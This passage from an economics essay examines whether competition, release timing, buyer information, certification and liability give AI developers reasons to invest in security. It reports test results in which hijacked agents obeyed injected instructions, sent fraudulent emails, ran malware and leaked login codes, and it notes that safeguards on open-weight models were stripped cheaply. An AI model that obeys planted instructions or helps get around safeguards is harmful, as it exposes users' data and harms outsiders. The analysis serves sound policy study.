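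*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, an earlier workshop paper by Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), estimated that competition led vendors to release patches 52 days sooner on average, because customers could compare rivals and punish the slow ones. The risk that another vendor's patch would reveal the flaw sped up release by a further 24 days. Vendors with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. The estimates in the published version may differ.

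Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found the opposite for web browsers, which are free to users and earn money mainly from search advertising. Vendors patched flaws about five days faster when they had one competitor fewer, compared with an average of 100 days from report to patch. Jo studied 586 cases of browser flaws patched between 2007 and 2016, when between four and eight browsers had more than 0.5% of the market. The five-day estimate allows for the type and severity of the flaw, the vendor, the age of the software, the timing of public disclosure and the general trend.

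That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from one to ten days. About three quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the result largely reflects how one company behaved as its market changed. The published version, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), uses data from 2009 to 2018 and finds an effect in the same direction.

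Both versions also find that having fewer rivals helps less when a vendor becomes very dominant. The 2017 version has weaker evidence for this than for its main result. Only one of its two statistical methods gives a clear effect, and under that method more severe flaws appear to take longer to patch, while under the other they take less time.

Jo explains the main result with a simple model in which browsers win users in proportion to their share of the total security on offer. A monopolist invests nothing, because it has no users to gain. Each firm invests the most when there are two competitors. With each additional competitor, an improvement wins over fewer users, so every firm invests less. Loyal users, who never switch, reduce investment for the same reason.

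Both sets of findings could be true. Arora and colleagues counted the companies facing the same flaw at the same time, a situation in which a slow vendor is easy to spot. Jo counted all the companies in a market, whether or not users could compare their security. Competition may therefore speed up repairs when customers can see who is late, but have little effect or even slow repairs when there are simply more firms. Jo's findings also don't refute de Cornière and Taylor's prediction that competition raises security among advertising firms, because that prediction is about how similar two products are, while Jo's findings are about how many products there are. Neither Arora and colleagues nor Jo measured how much vendors spent to avoid flaws before release.

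A jailbreak that works on several developers' models would be the AI equivalent of a shared software flaw. If the software evidence carries over to AI, publishing how long each developer took to fix the jailbreak would improve security more than adding another competitor would.

### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising in AI

An AI developer can use the same model to sell subscriptions to individuals, charge businesses for usage and show advertisements to people who pay nothing. The theories treat these as separate kinds of company. The theories make the following predictions for harm to the developer's own customers.

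| Source of revenue | Closest model | Likely spending on security |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions from individuals | De Cornière and Taylor's price competition | Too little; informed buyers help mainly while the market is still growing |
| Usage fees from businesses that build products | Tsoy's supply chain, with price competition between providers | Often too little by the provider; the businesses add protection of their own |
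| Advertising | De Cornière and Taylor's advertising firms | Too little if few users notice security; possibly too much if many do and the products are similar |

Neither model fits usage fees perfectly. Tsoy includes the businesses that resell an AI model's abilities but leaves out rivalry between providers, while de Cornière and Taylor include the rivalry but leave out the resellers. Business buyers are more likely than individuals to employ people who can judge security. This should help in a growing market. In a mature one, de Cornière and Taylor's argument implies that it could make providers more reluctant to invest, though that is hard to believe without evidence. Large business customers can also write security requirements into their contracts, which neither model allows for.

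A developer that earns money in all three ways has only one set of model weights to protect, and much of its training against prompt injection protects every customer. Its spending on security will therefore depend on all three incentives, weighted by how much revenue each group of customers brings in and how easily that group would leave. A developer that depends on a few large business customers may protect its free users well as a side effect.

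The price effect also depends on larger firms attracting more attackers. This is plausible for prompt injection, since a hidden instruction aimed at the most popular assistant reaches the most victims. It is less plausible for theft of model weights, because a thief cares about what the model can do, and a model with few users may be worth just as much to steal. In that case, spending less to protect the weights would not soften price competition, and the developer's security spending would depend mostly on its own potential loss.

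### When the victims are not customers

In both models, firms invest in security because they would bear losses themselves or because their customers care about the risk. Losses to outsiders give firms neither reason to invest, so adding those losses to de Cornière and Taylor's formulas raises the level of security that is best for society without changing the level firms choose.

Harm to outsiders can turn apparent overinvestment into underinvestment. In one example, advertising firms with half their users informed and each user worth 5 stop about 68% of attacks, while the best level for firms and users alone is 60%. But if each successful attack also costs outsiders more than about 0.67, two thirds of what it costs the firm, 68% is too little.

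Jailbreaks are a harder case because they usually don't harm the customer. When L is zero, advertising revenue and the share of informed users no longer affect the advertising firms' decision, because nobody switches to a product for protecting other people. Suppose each successful jailbreak does 0.1 units of harm to the developer's reputation and 1 unit of harm to outsiders. In the same model, firms funded by advertising would stop about 9% of attempts and firms that compete on price about 6%, although the best level is 52%. The exact percentages mean little, since de Cornière and Taylor did not design the model for jailbreaks. But making the two firms' products more alike would not raise either figure.

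Competition could even lower protection. Safeguards sometimes refuse harmless requests, and customers tired of refusals can switch to a less cautious developer. Tsoy's provider faces a similar problem, because the firms it sells to won't pay a higher fee to prevent harm that costs them nothing.

Some customers care about outsiders, or at least about being associated with harm to them. A bank might drop a developer whose model is repeatedly used in cyberattacks, and advertisers might do the same. De Cornière and Taylor find that advertisers who avoid insecure firms raise the return on security, but that this doesn't change their general conclusions. Without a change in the law, pressure from such customers would be the main way for competition to improve security against harm to outsiders, and the customers would have to know which developer's model was involved.

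## Releasing early and fixing later

Firms compete on speed as well as price. Testing and other security work delay a product, so a firm that gains a lot by releasing first has a reason to skimp on that work, whatever price it charges.

### Why software makers shipped first

Anderson traced the habit to three features of software markets. A program is often worth more to each user when many others use it, which economists call a network effect. The first copy may cost millions to produce, while further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who already use one product find it expensive to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, and an early lead helps decide which one.

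Anderson cites a result from network economics that a customer base should be worth the total cost of its customers switching to a competitor. If ten million customers would each have to spend $100 to switch, winning them is worth about $1 billion, and few vendors would risk losing them for a few months of extra testing. Anderson therefore considered it perfectly rational in many such markets to say "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", an attitude then associated with Microsoft.

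Security can also deter the outside programmers a platform needs. Windows 95 and 98 had little security, and application developers could easily bypass the access controls in Windows NT. Anderson argues that mandatory security would have made those developers' work harder, so Microsoft left the burden of security with users. Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that once a vendor dominates, it may add more security than customers need, designed to make leaving harder. These explanations of well-known cases don't measure how much insecurity the race to market caused.

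### When cheap patches make early release worthwhile

In *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), Arora, Caulkins and Telang model a vendor that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in repairing it afterwards. A patch costs about the same to write however many customers need it, but the revenue lost by delaying release grows with the number of customers. Vendors with larger markets therefore release earlier, with more bugs, and fix them afterwards.

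Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor earns $2 per customer each month, another month of testing would remove a flaw, and a patch after release would cost $1 million. With 100,000 customers, waiting a month costs the vendor $200,000, so it tests first. With ten million customers, waiting costs $20 million, so it releases now and patches later. A carmaker with the same monthly earnings per customer that had to spend $5 per car on a recall would test first in both cases, because its repair bill grows with its sales.

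Early release can be good for customers too. Arora, Caulkins and Telang find that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Suppose in the example that each customer gains $1 from having the program a month sooner and loses $0.50 to the flaw before the patch arrives. With 450,000 customers, the vendor waits, because a delay costs it $900,000, which is $100,000 less than releasing early would. But customers would gain $225,000 from early release, so they and the vendor together would be $125,000 better off.

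Competition has the opposite effect. In an earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) add a second firm to the model and find that the firm with the more valuable product always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product starts with more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patches.

Releasing early also lets users help find the bugs. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) quotes Microsoft's statement that automatic error reports enabled it to address 29% of the errors involving Windows XP in the system's first service pack. Such reporting works better for accidents than for attacks, because a crashing program can send a report by itself, whereas someone who has found a working jailbreak may keep it secret.

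The case for early release is weaker when the flaw hurts outsiders. Using the figures above, society gains $24 million from an early release to ten million customers. If attackers could also use the flaw to do $30 million of damage to other people, society would lose $6 million overall, but the vendor would still release early.

The case for releasing early and fixing later also weakens when the fix doesn't reach everyone. *Network security* (Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, 2010) points out that an update protects only the customers who install it, while its publication helps attackers work out the flaw. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry ransomware struck more than 200,000 computers that lacked it. According to *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), the time needed to turn a patch into a working attack has since fallen from days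 or weeks to hours.

A hosted AI model avoids the installation problem, because users reach it through the developer's servers and an update protects them all at once. That makes fixing flaws after release more effective, but it may also encourage carelessness. *Patching the Cloud* compares vendors that host their software with vendors whose customers run it themselves. The hosting vendor bears more of the cost of defects, yet it profits most by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them.

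### How strongly AI developers hold their customers

Anderson's three conditions apply unevenly to AI. Network effects look weak, since a chatbot is not much more useful to one person because others use it too. But a provider with many users collects more conversations and corrections to learn from, as Taboga (2026) observes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*.

Developing an AI model has enormous fixed costs, but serving each additional customer also takes scarce computing power. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. An early leader in AI therefore can't supply the whole market as easily as Microsoft could by copying Windows.

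The evidence on switching costs is mixed. Taboga attributes them to conversation histories that don't transfer, tools that businesses have built into their workflows, and the credentials and access policies attached to those tools. Careful security settings can thus become a reason to stay with a provider, much as Anderson and Moore described. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that each provider has its own format for connecting a model to tools, although a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, has made switching easier.

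Some lock-in is very brief. Providers temporarily store text they have already processed and charge less to use it again. In a test of two providers, *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) found that moving a 100,000-token conversation to the rival cost about 25 times as much as continuing it, even though the rival was 44% cheaper when neither provider had the text stored.

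Many customers have switched models where switching is easy. Taboga estimates that on OpenRouter, a marketplace where a buyer can change models by editing a single line, the share of traffic handled by closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% in January 2026 to 23% in July. Traffic to those models still nearly tripled because the market grew so fast. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that across the wider market, a standard index of concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal-sized firms to five.

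Other customers are probably less likely to switch. OpenRouter attracts software developers who want the option to switch, and its data leave out large companies with negotiated contracts. In a small survey of 69 paying ChatGPT users, reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), about 20% said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose 25%, and 44% said they would keep their plan.

### What an early lead is worth

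In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) measured how long leading model versions keep their share of revenue on OpenRouter. A leading version loses half its share within twelve weeks of its initial rise and 96% within a year. Newer versions from rival developers take about four fifths of the lost share.

This differs from the prize Anderson described, but it also gives developers a reason not to delay a release. A version released four weeks late misses the four weeks when it would have earned the most, while its rivals keep improving. At the rate of decline that Zhang and colleagues estimate, about 7% a week, it would lose roughly 24% of its lifetime revenue in a market of constant size. If the market grew as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenues, the loss would be about 15% to 18%. This rough calculation assumes that the delay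 does nothing to improve the model and that, once released, the late version has the same market share it would have had by then if released on time.

The software vendors Anderson described hurried because a lead could last for years, and a firm that had won its market could then turn to security. AI developers may instead hurry because a lead is short. The leading model versions that Zhang and colleagues followed faced a comparable release from a rival more than once every two weeks, so their developers may have no quiet period in which to fix security problems.

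Weak lock-in also has a benefit, because customers harmed by poor security can leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, since safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it predicts that AI companies will neglect research into unlikely catastrophes.

Developers may also think they are racing for more than revenue. Some people in the industry believe that whoever first builds AI that can match people at most tasks will decide the future of humanity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) recounts a 2016 result by Armstrong and colleagues, who showed that the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms share the risk of a disaster. The firms keep racing when the risk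 is low and stop when it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. These models concern safety in general, so they apply to security only where protection slows a developer down.

### Which failures a developer can repair

Selling first and fixing later makes sense only if the later fix works. For AI models, whether it works depends on who controls the copy people use.

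| Failure | What the developer can do afterwards | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | Update the filters or retrain the model | Harmful help already given |
| Prompt injection | Update the model and help businesses change their products | Data already leaked, actions already taken |
| Tampered training data | Withdraw the version and retrain on clean data | Harm already done, and any copies outside its control |
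| Unauthorised distillation | Close accounts and limit further copying | The rival's use of outputs it has collected |
| Stolen weights | Prevent the next theft | The thief's possession of the model |
| Flaw in published weights | Publish a better version | Use of copies already downloaded |

Suppose a developer's hosted model has a weak filter. Four more weeks of testing would fix it, but the delay would cost the developer and its customers $40 million. If the developer launches now, users will find a jailbreak that does $10 million of harm a week to outsiders, and the developer will need two weeks and $500,000 to notice and repair it. Launching now therefore costs $20.5 million, including the harm to outsiders, which is about half the cost of waiting.

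That result depends on a quick repair, because waiting would be cheaper if the developer took more than about four weeks. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) similarly concludes that when vendors pay outsiders to report flaws, the payments can justify an earlier release, but slow patching can cancel the advantage. If two weeks of access were enough to help someone cause a catastrophe, updating the filter afterwards would be of little use.

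Suppose instead that the filter works, but launching means copying the weights to new data centres whose security is unfinished. Launching now carries a 5% chance of theft, and waiting four weeks would reduce it to 1%. The delay again costs $40 million. A stolen copy would also do $10 million of harm a week, but the developer could not update it. If it stayed dangerous for three years, the total harm would be $1.56 billion, so reducing the chance of theft by four percentage points would avoid about $62 million in expected harm. That is more than the delay costs, so waiting is the better choice even though theft is unlikely and the jailbreak was certain.

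The developer might still launch. Suppose its share of the cost of delay is $30 million and it would lose $300 million if the weights were stolen. Waiting would then save it only $12 million in expected losses. Setting aside money for repairs doesn't change this, because the developer can't repair a stolen copy.

Whether to wait depends mainly on how long the stolen copy adds to the danger. If anyone could download an equally capable model after six months, the theft would add only $260 million of harm, and waiting would prevent about $10 million of it on average, so launching without waiting would be right. With these figures, the outsiders' losses that waiting prevents are enough on their own to cover its cost only if the copy adds to the danger for about two years or more.

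A developer may lose interest in guarding a model while it is still useful to criminals. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trained model does not wear out, and it answers as well years later as on the day of its release. Its commercial value falls mainly because rivals offer something better, so an old version could be worth little to its developer.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of the model from the start, because others can run and retrain it on their own machines. This is useful to customers who want to adapt the model or keep their data in-house. A company that hosts a copy can add a filter, but someone who wants to avoid it can run another copy. The developer can reduce the risk by first offering the model as a hosted service, fixing the flaws users expose, and only then deciding whether to publish the weights.

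Hosting also lets a developer choose who gets access first. Landolt and colleagues model an AI system that helps attackers find software flaws and helps defenders repair them. Defenders need longer because they must test a patch and wait for users to install it, so they fall behind if both sides get the model at once. Early access gives defenders a head start. Mozilla, for instance, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release.

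In the model, such a head start is the developer's best choice even after accounting for what it loses by delaying. But Landolt and colleagues assume that the developer values the defenders' welfare. A developer that cared only about revenue would have less reason to wait.

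## Buyers who cannot tell secure products from insecure ones

Competition rewards a developer for security only when buyers can recognise it. De Cornière and Taylor assume that at least some buyers can. If almost no buyers can tell the difference, a secure product may sell for no more than an insecure one, and developers may stop making secure products. Economists call this a lemons market, after American slang for a bad car.

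### The lemons argument

The economist George Akerlof introduced the argument in 1970 with the example of used cars, and Anderson applied it to security products. Suppose 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale. Only the sellers know which cars are good.

1. A buyer has an even chance of getting a good car, so he pays no more than the average value of $2,000.
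2. Nobody who owns a good car will sell it for $1,000 less than it is worth, so only bad cars stay on the market.
3. Buyers discover that they are getting only bad cars and stop paying more than $1,000.

The $2,000 price therefore cannot last, and the good cars go unsold even though some people would happily have paid $3,000 for one.

The argument has several premises, and any of them can fail. Buyers must be unable to tell good cars from bad ones, and owners of good cars must have no way to prove their quality, such as a believable guarantee. The average price must be too low for those owners. If they were willing to sell for $1,900, they would accept $2,000 and the market would survive. Finally, buyers must notice what they are getting. Otherwise the price stays at $2,000 and owners of bad cars keep selling them for more than they are worth.

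A used car is good or bad before it comes up for sale, whereas an AI developer decides how secure to make its model. Suppose that customers would pay $30 a month for an email assistant that resists prompt injection well and $20 for one that doesn't. Running the assistant costs $10 per customer, and protecting it costs another $6. Protection is worth buying, since customers value it at $10, which is more than it costs. But if half the developers provide it and customers can't tell which, customers will pay only $25. A developer with protection then earns $9 per customer, and one without it earns $15. Each developer that provides protection gains by dropping it, so the price falls to $20 and they all earn $10. A developer whose customers could recognise good protection would earn $14.

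A developer can also change its security after the sale. Anderson and Moore distinguish between hidden information and hidden action in a passage reproduced in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007). A customer who tests a model before signing a contract learns something about its quality that day, but can't learn from the test whether the developer will cut its monitoring staff six months later.

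Customers may never find out how secure their AI assistant is, whereas car buyers eventually learn what they bought, and the reputation of a dealer who sells bad cars suffers. If nobody attacks it, a weak assistant looks as safe as a strong one, and a successful attack may leave no trace. Checking can also be legally risky. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, gives the example of a hospital that uses an AI agent to process insurance claims. To detect prompt injection, the hospital needs detailed records of what the agent did, but those records can contain protected health information. ICLE argues that uncertainty about privacy law leads companies to keep fewer such records than security requires.

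### Do sellers know more than buyers?

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, agrees that buyers can't tell how well security products work but argues that sellers can't either. His example is a burglar alarm. The owner can check that it beeps, but not that it keeps burglars out. Hiring a burglar to test it would show only what that burglar could do, and real burglars look for whatever the test missed. The manufacturer has the same difficulty, so it has little private knowledge to share with buyers. Grigg calls the products in such a market silver bullets, because people sell them as effective when nobody can show that they are.

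Buyers in this position, he argues, choose what protects them from blame. Bad publicity after a breach can cost a company more than the breach itself, and rivals make it worse by pointing out that they use different protection, which they can't do if the company buys the same products as everyone else. Companies therefore settle on a common list of "best practices" and resist even good additions, because all of them would have to pay. Anderson had similarly noticed managers knowingly buying inferior products from famous suppliers because nobody would fire them for it.

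Grigg's objection changes the remedy. If sellers know how secure their products are, they can be made to reveal it, for example through guarantees or compulsory disclosure. If they don't, someone has to find out first, so Grigg favours better measurements, shared information about attacks and public reporting of breaches. He has little faith in improving the list of best practices, because attackers adapt faster than the list changes. In late 2004, American banking regulators began requiring a second proof of identity at login, and within a year there was a type of attack that could get around it.

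The evidence for sellers' ignorance is weak, as Grigg acknowledges. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), he discusses a survey by the research firm Forrester for Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly every company surveyed rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely. This suggests that buyers don't know what works, but it isn't evidence of what sellers know. Grigg proposed comparing suppliers' claims with their customers' incident rates, which would be a much better test.

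Both accounts fit parts of AI model security. A developer knows who can access its model weights and how often its alarms have failed, and its customers usually don't. For its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the outside evaluator METR saw examples withheld from the public and concluded that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But a developer may not know whether its controls would stop a leading state's spies, and even RAND's experts disagreed about that.

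The developer's advantage is smaller for jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developer knows how its model did against the attacks it tried, but it can't know what attackers will invent next. Anyone with access to the model can attack it, so a buyer with enough skill and time could learn much of what the developer knows. Most buyers have neither, but one outside tester could test the model for all of them.

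### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested whether people choose better among AI systems when they learn more about them. The researchers recruited 330 people online and gave each of them 30 decisions: ten about whether a skin image showed cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. Each correct answer earned about ten cents. After every decision, participants found out whether the answer was right, and the ten systems then changed so that nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

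Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others got partial disclosure, which showed each system's score on an accuracy test, but a third of the lemons scored as well as the good systems. Each of these six combinations had one group of 50 participants. A seventh group of 30 faced nine lemons with full disclosure, which also showed the quality of each system's training data and so identified every lemon.

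With six lemons, picking a system at random gives the right answer 45% of the time. Four of the six systems with high scores are good, so choosing only among those raises the figure to 65%. Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, so using AI should improve their results only if they use the accuracy score to choose a system.

Participants who saw the scores chose far fewer lemons than those who saw only names, although both groups used AI about equally often. They gave about 1.2 more correct answers in every ten when three systems were lemons and 0.8 more when six were. With nine lemons, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Full disclosure raised correct answers by about three in ten compared with no disclosure. Participants still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to AI, even though they could identify a system that was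 right 90% of the time.

Participants who saw only names learned little about how common lemons were, even with feedback after every decision. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. The price in Anderson's example collapses because buyers realise only bad cars are left. Buyers who learn as slowly as these participants might keep overpaying for insecure products, so a lemons market could persist without an obvious fall in price.

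The experiment can't show whether good sellers leave such a market, because the researchers simulated the sellers and fixed the prices. It also tested accuracy, not security. Participants learned at once when a system gave a wrong answer, but a company may never learn that hidden instructions made its assistant leak data. Labels might therefore help buyers of security more than they helped these participants, but they would go out of date as attackers found new methods.

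### When better information would not help

A company may buy an insecure product because it can't recognise a better one, but there are other explanations. Security may be worth less to the company than it costs. A company that uses a model only to sort public restaurant reviews, with no access to customer data or other systems, can sensibly choose the cheapest one. The harm may also fall on other people. Varian's computer owner won't pay to protect strangers from his machine, even if he knows the protection is good.

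| Why the buyer chooses an insecure product | AI example | Likely effect of publishing reliable tests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| He can't recognise a secure one | An email assistant that is easy to hijack | He switches or pays more | Tests, certificates, warranties |
| Security is worth less to him than it costs | A model that only sorts public reviews | Little | None needed, if nobody else is at risk |
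| The harm falls on others | A model that is easy to jailbreak | Little | Rules, or making someone responsible pay for the harm |

Buyers may also seem not to care about security because they underestimate the danger. They would need information about attacks before a comparison of products could help them.

### What companies choose

American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models shows how some buyers weigh security against price. After a seven-month investigation, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) concluded that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Airbnb, one of the report's three case studies, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House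 Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. In an earlier letter to Airbnb, the committees quoted its chief executive as calling Qwen "fast and cheap". DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and put to use 25 families of Chinese models.

Independent tests of some Chinese models had been public for a year by then. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It measured agent hijacking, which is prompt injection against a model that carries out tasks for its user. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malware and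 gave away passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that in one test the DeepSeek agent tried to send attackers its user's login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

DeepSeek's model also complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's across 13 tests and cost 35% less, so some buyers may have misjudged the price as well as the security.

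In July 2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. To test hijacking, it picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and measured how often that attack worked through emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no results of its own on this kind of security. A buyer who relied on the developer's results therefore could not have compared GLM-5.2 with its rivals.

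The safeguards on GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 still let both models help with cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The harm this does depends on what the model can do, so a model that never refuses may be less dangerous than a more capable one that usually does. CAISI reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the most capable American models completed 28.5.

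These two kinds of result matter differently to a company choosing a model. Airbnb has good reason to care whether a guest's message could hijack its support assistant, but little commercial reason to care whether the same model would help a stranger write malware. Its choice hardly affects the malware risk anyway, because the stranger can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. According to the House report, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

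American companies kept adopting Chinese models after CAISI published its first results, and AP (2026) reported that these models were gaining ground in the United States by July 2026. A lack of published information therefore can't fully explain their adoption, but this doesn't prove that buyers are indifferent to security. The results above cover DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, not Airbnb's customised Qwen models, and companies can add their own protections. Open-weight models also have a security advantage. Airbnb runs its copies on computers in the United States, so it doesn't have to send customers' messages to Alibaba.

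Mark Montgomery, a security expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, takes a harsher view, telling Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies will always ignore security to save money up front. The three case studies can't support a claim that broad. DoorDash said it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one built into a larger system might take up to six months. Trying a cheap model is less risky for a company that can switch that easily.

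The clearest example of hidden quality is Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere. Anysphere built its main model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it. Until then, a Cursor customer could have read every test of Moonshot's models without knowing that they were relevant to Cursor. Even relevant tests might miss security flaws. The House report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics, which an ordinary coding test would probably not reveal.

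Sellers of cheap models sometimes work on security. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But however long a developer works on controls, they offer limited protection if others can remove them for a few thousand dollars.

There is little evidence on whether business buyers pay extra for security. The 2010 Forrester survey that Grigg discussed found that companies' security budgets followed compliance requirements more than security itself. The survey wasn't about AI, but it fits his view that companies buy what protects them from blame. Contract prices for AI models that differ in security and little else would be far more informative.

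### Certificates, ratings, outside tests and warranties

A certificate is informative only if secure sellers can get it more cheaply than insecure ones. Grigg takes this condition from the economist Michael Spence, who applied it to university degrees. Suppose a security certificate would bring an AI developer $5 million in extra profit before the cost of getting it. If a secure developer can get it for $2 million and an insecure one would need to spend $8 million, only the secure one applies. If a lenient evaluator lets the insecure developer pass for $3 million, both apply, and buyers can't use the certificate to tell them apart.

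The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products, gave evaluators a reason to be lenient. Under an earlier American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. A later European scheme made vendors pay for their own evaluations, and the Common Criteria kept that rule. Anderson argues that this encouraged vendors to look for the evaluator that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. Evaluators who cut corners could in theory lose their licences, but he considers that threat too weak.

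Anderson was involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations, and none had turned out satisfactorily. Disputed evaluations are probably worse than most, so his experience doesn't show how common bad ones were. But an AI developer that chooses and pays its own evaluator creates the same incentive. A certificate can even leave the buyer worse off. If a customer claims that somebody forged his digital signature, a court may be less willing to make the vendor of an officially certified product hand over its technical documents.

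Those who rely on an evaluation could pay for it instead. Insurers have run laboratories that test equipment for their member companies, and a group of large customers could do the same for AI models. Grigg doubts that standard tests work as well for security as they do for electrical goods, because attackers look for what the tests leave out. A customer group would therefore need to keep changing its tests.

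Ratings with several grades can encourage companies to keep improving or to stop at the lowest grade. Japan's economy ministry, METI, announced a scheme in December 2025 that rates companies' security from three to five stars. For three stars, a company assesses itself and a security expert confirms the result. Four and five stars require certification by an outside body.

*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the Gordon-Loeb model to this scheme. In the model, companies without stars lose business as more customers demand stars. Suppose a company has 100 contracts, each worth $10,000 in profit, and half the market demands stars. With no stars it keeps 50 contracts, with three it keeps all 100, and with four it would have 110. The first three stars are worth $500,000, but the fourth adds only $100,000. If the fourth costs $200,000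 and prevents less than $100,000 of expected losses, the company stops at three.

In Kanai and Matsuura's simulations, generous subsidies for three stars can weaken the incentive to earn a fourth, which they call the "checkbox compliance trap". They also assume that high ratings deter attackers, who can look them up. As with Shavell's barred windows, some of those attackers may move on to companies without stars. Formal standards may also achieve less than intended. ICLE observes that in Singapore, gaps in monitoring can persist even after organisations formally adopt security standards.

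A public body such as CAISI doesn't depend on vendors' fees, so it has less reason to be lenient. But its hijacking test for GLM-5.2 used publicly available attacks, and developers can train a model to resist those without making it much safer against new ones. Outsiders also can't measure how well a developer guards its weights unless the developer lets them inspect its security.

Reliable ratings might not raise security even if buyers used them. In de Cornière and Taylor's model of price competition, better-informed buyers can lead firms to invest less in security, at least when the market isn't growing. In the lemons argument, each seller takes the market price as given, so this effect doesn't arise.

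With a warranty, the seller backs its claims with its own money. Suppose a developer promises to pay a customer $1 million if prompt injection causes a data leak within a year. The promise costs the developer $10,000 on average if the chance of a leak is 1%, but $200,000 if it is 20%, so a developer that knows its product is insecure will be reluctant to make the offer. But if Grigg is right that developers don't know their own risk, a generous warranty may show only that the developer is optimistic.

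Warranties are also hard to write for AI products. The developer and the customer could disagree over whether a leak happened because the model was weak or because the customer gave it access to too much data, and a customer with a warranty has less reason to be careful. A new attack could work against thousands of customers at once and leave the developer with more claims than it can pay. A warranty also covers only the developer's customers, so a hospital that a criminal attacks with someone else's jailbroken model would get no compensation.

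## Liability and insurance

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Unlike a warranty, it can protect people who didn't buy the product, and the seller doesn't have to agree to it. Some of the best-known evidence that liability changes how firms spend on security comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Anderson reports that banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud.

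American banks probably spent their money better because every unexplained withdrawal cost them something, which gave them a reason to find out how thieves were getting in. A comparison of four countries can't rule out that other differences between their banks explain the result. The losses were also small and frequent, and they fell on customers, so the comparison is weak evidence about rare, enormous losses to strangers. But it suggests that the burden of proof can matter as much as the formal duty to pay. A company whose AI assistant leaks its data could struggle to prove its case, as British bank customers did, because the developer holds many of the relevant records.

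### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

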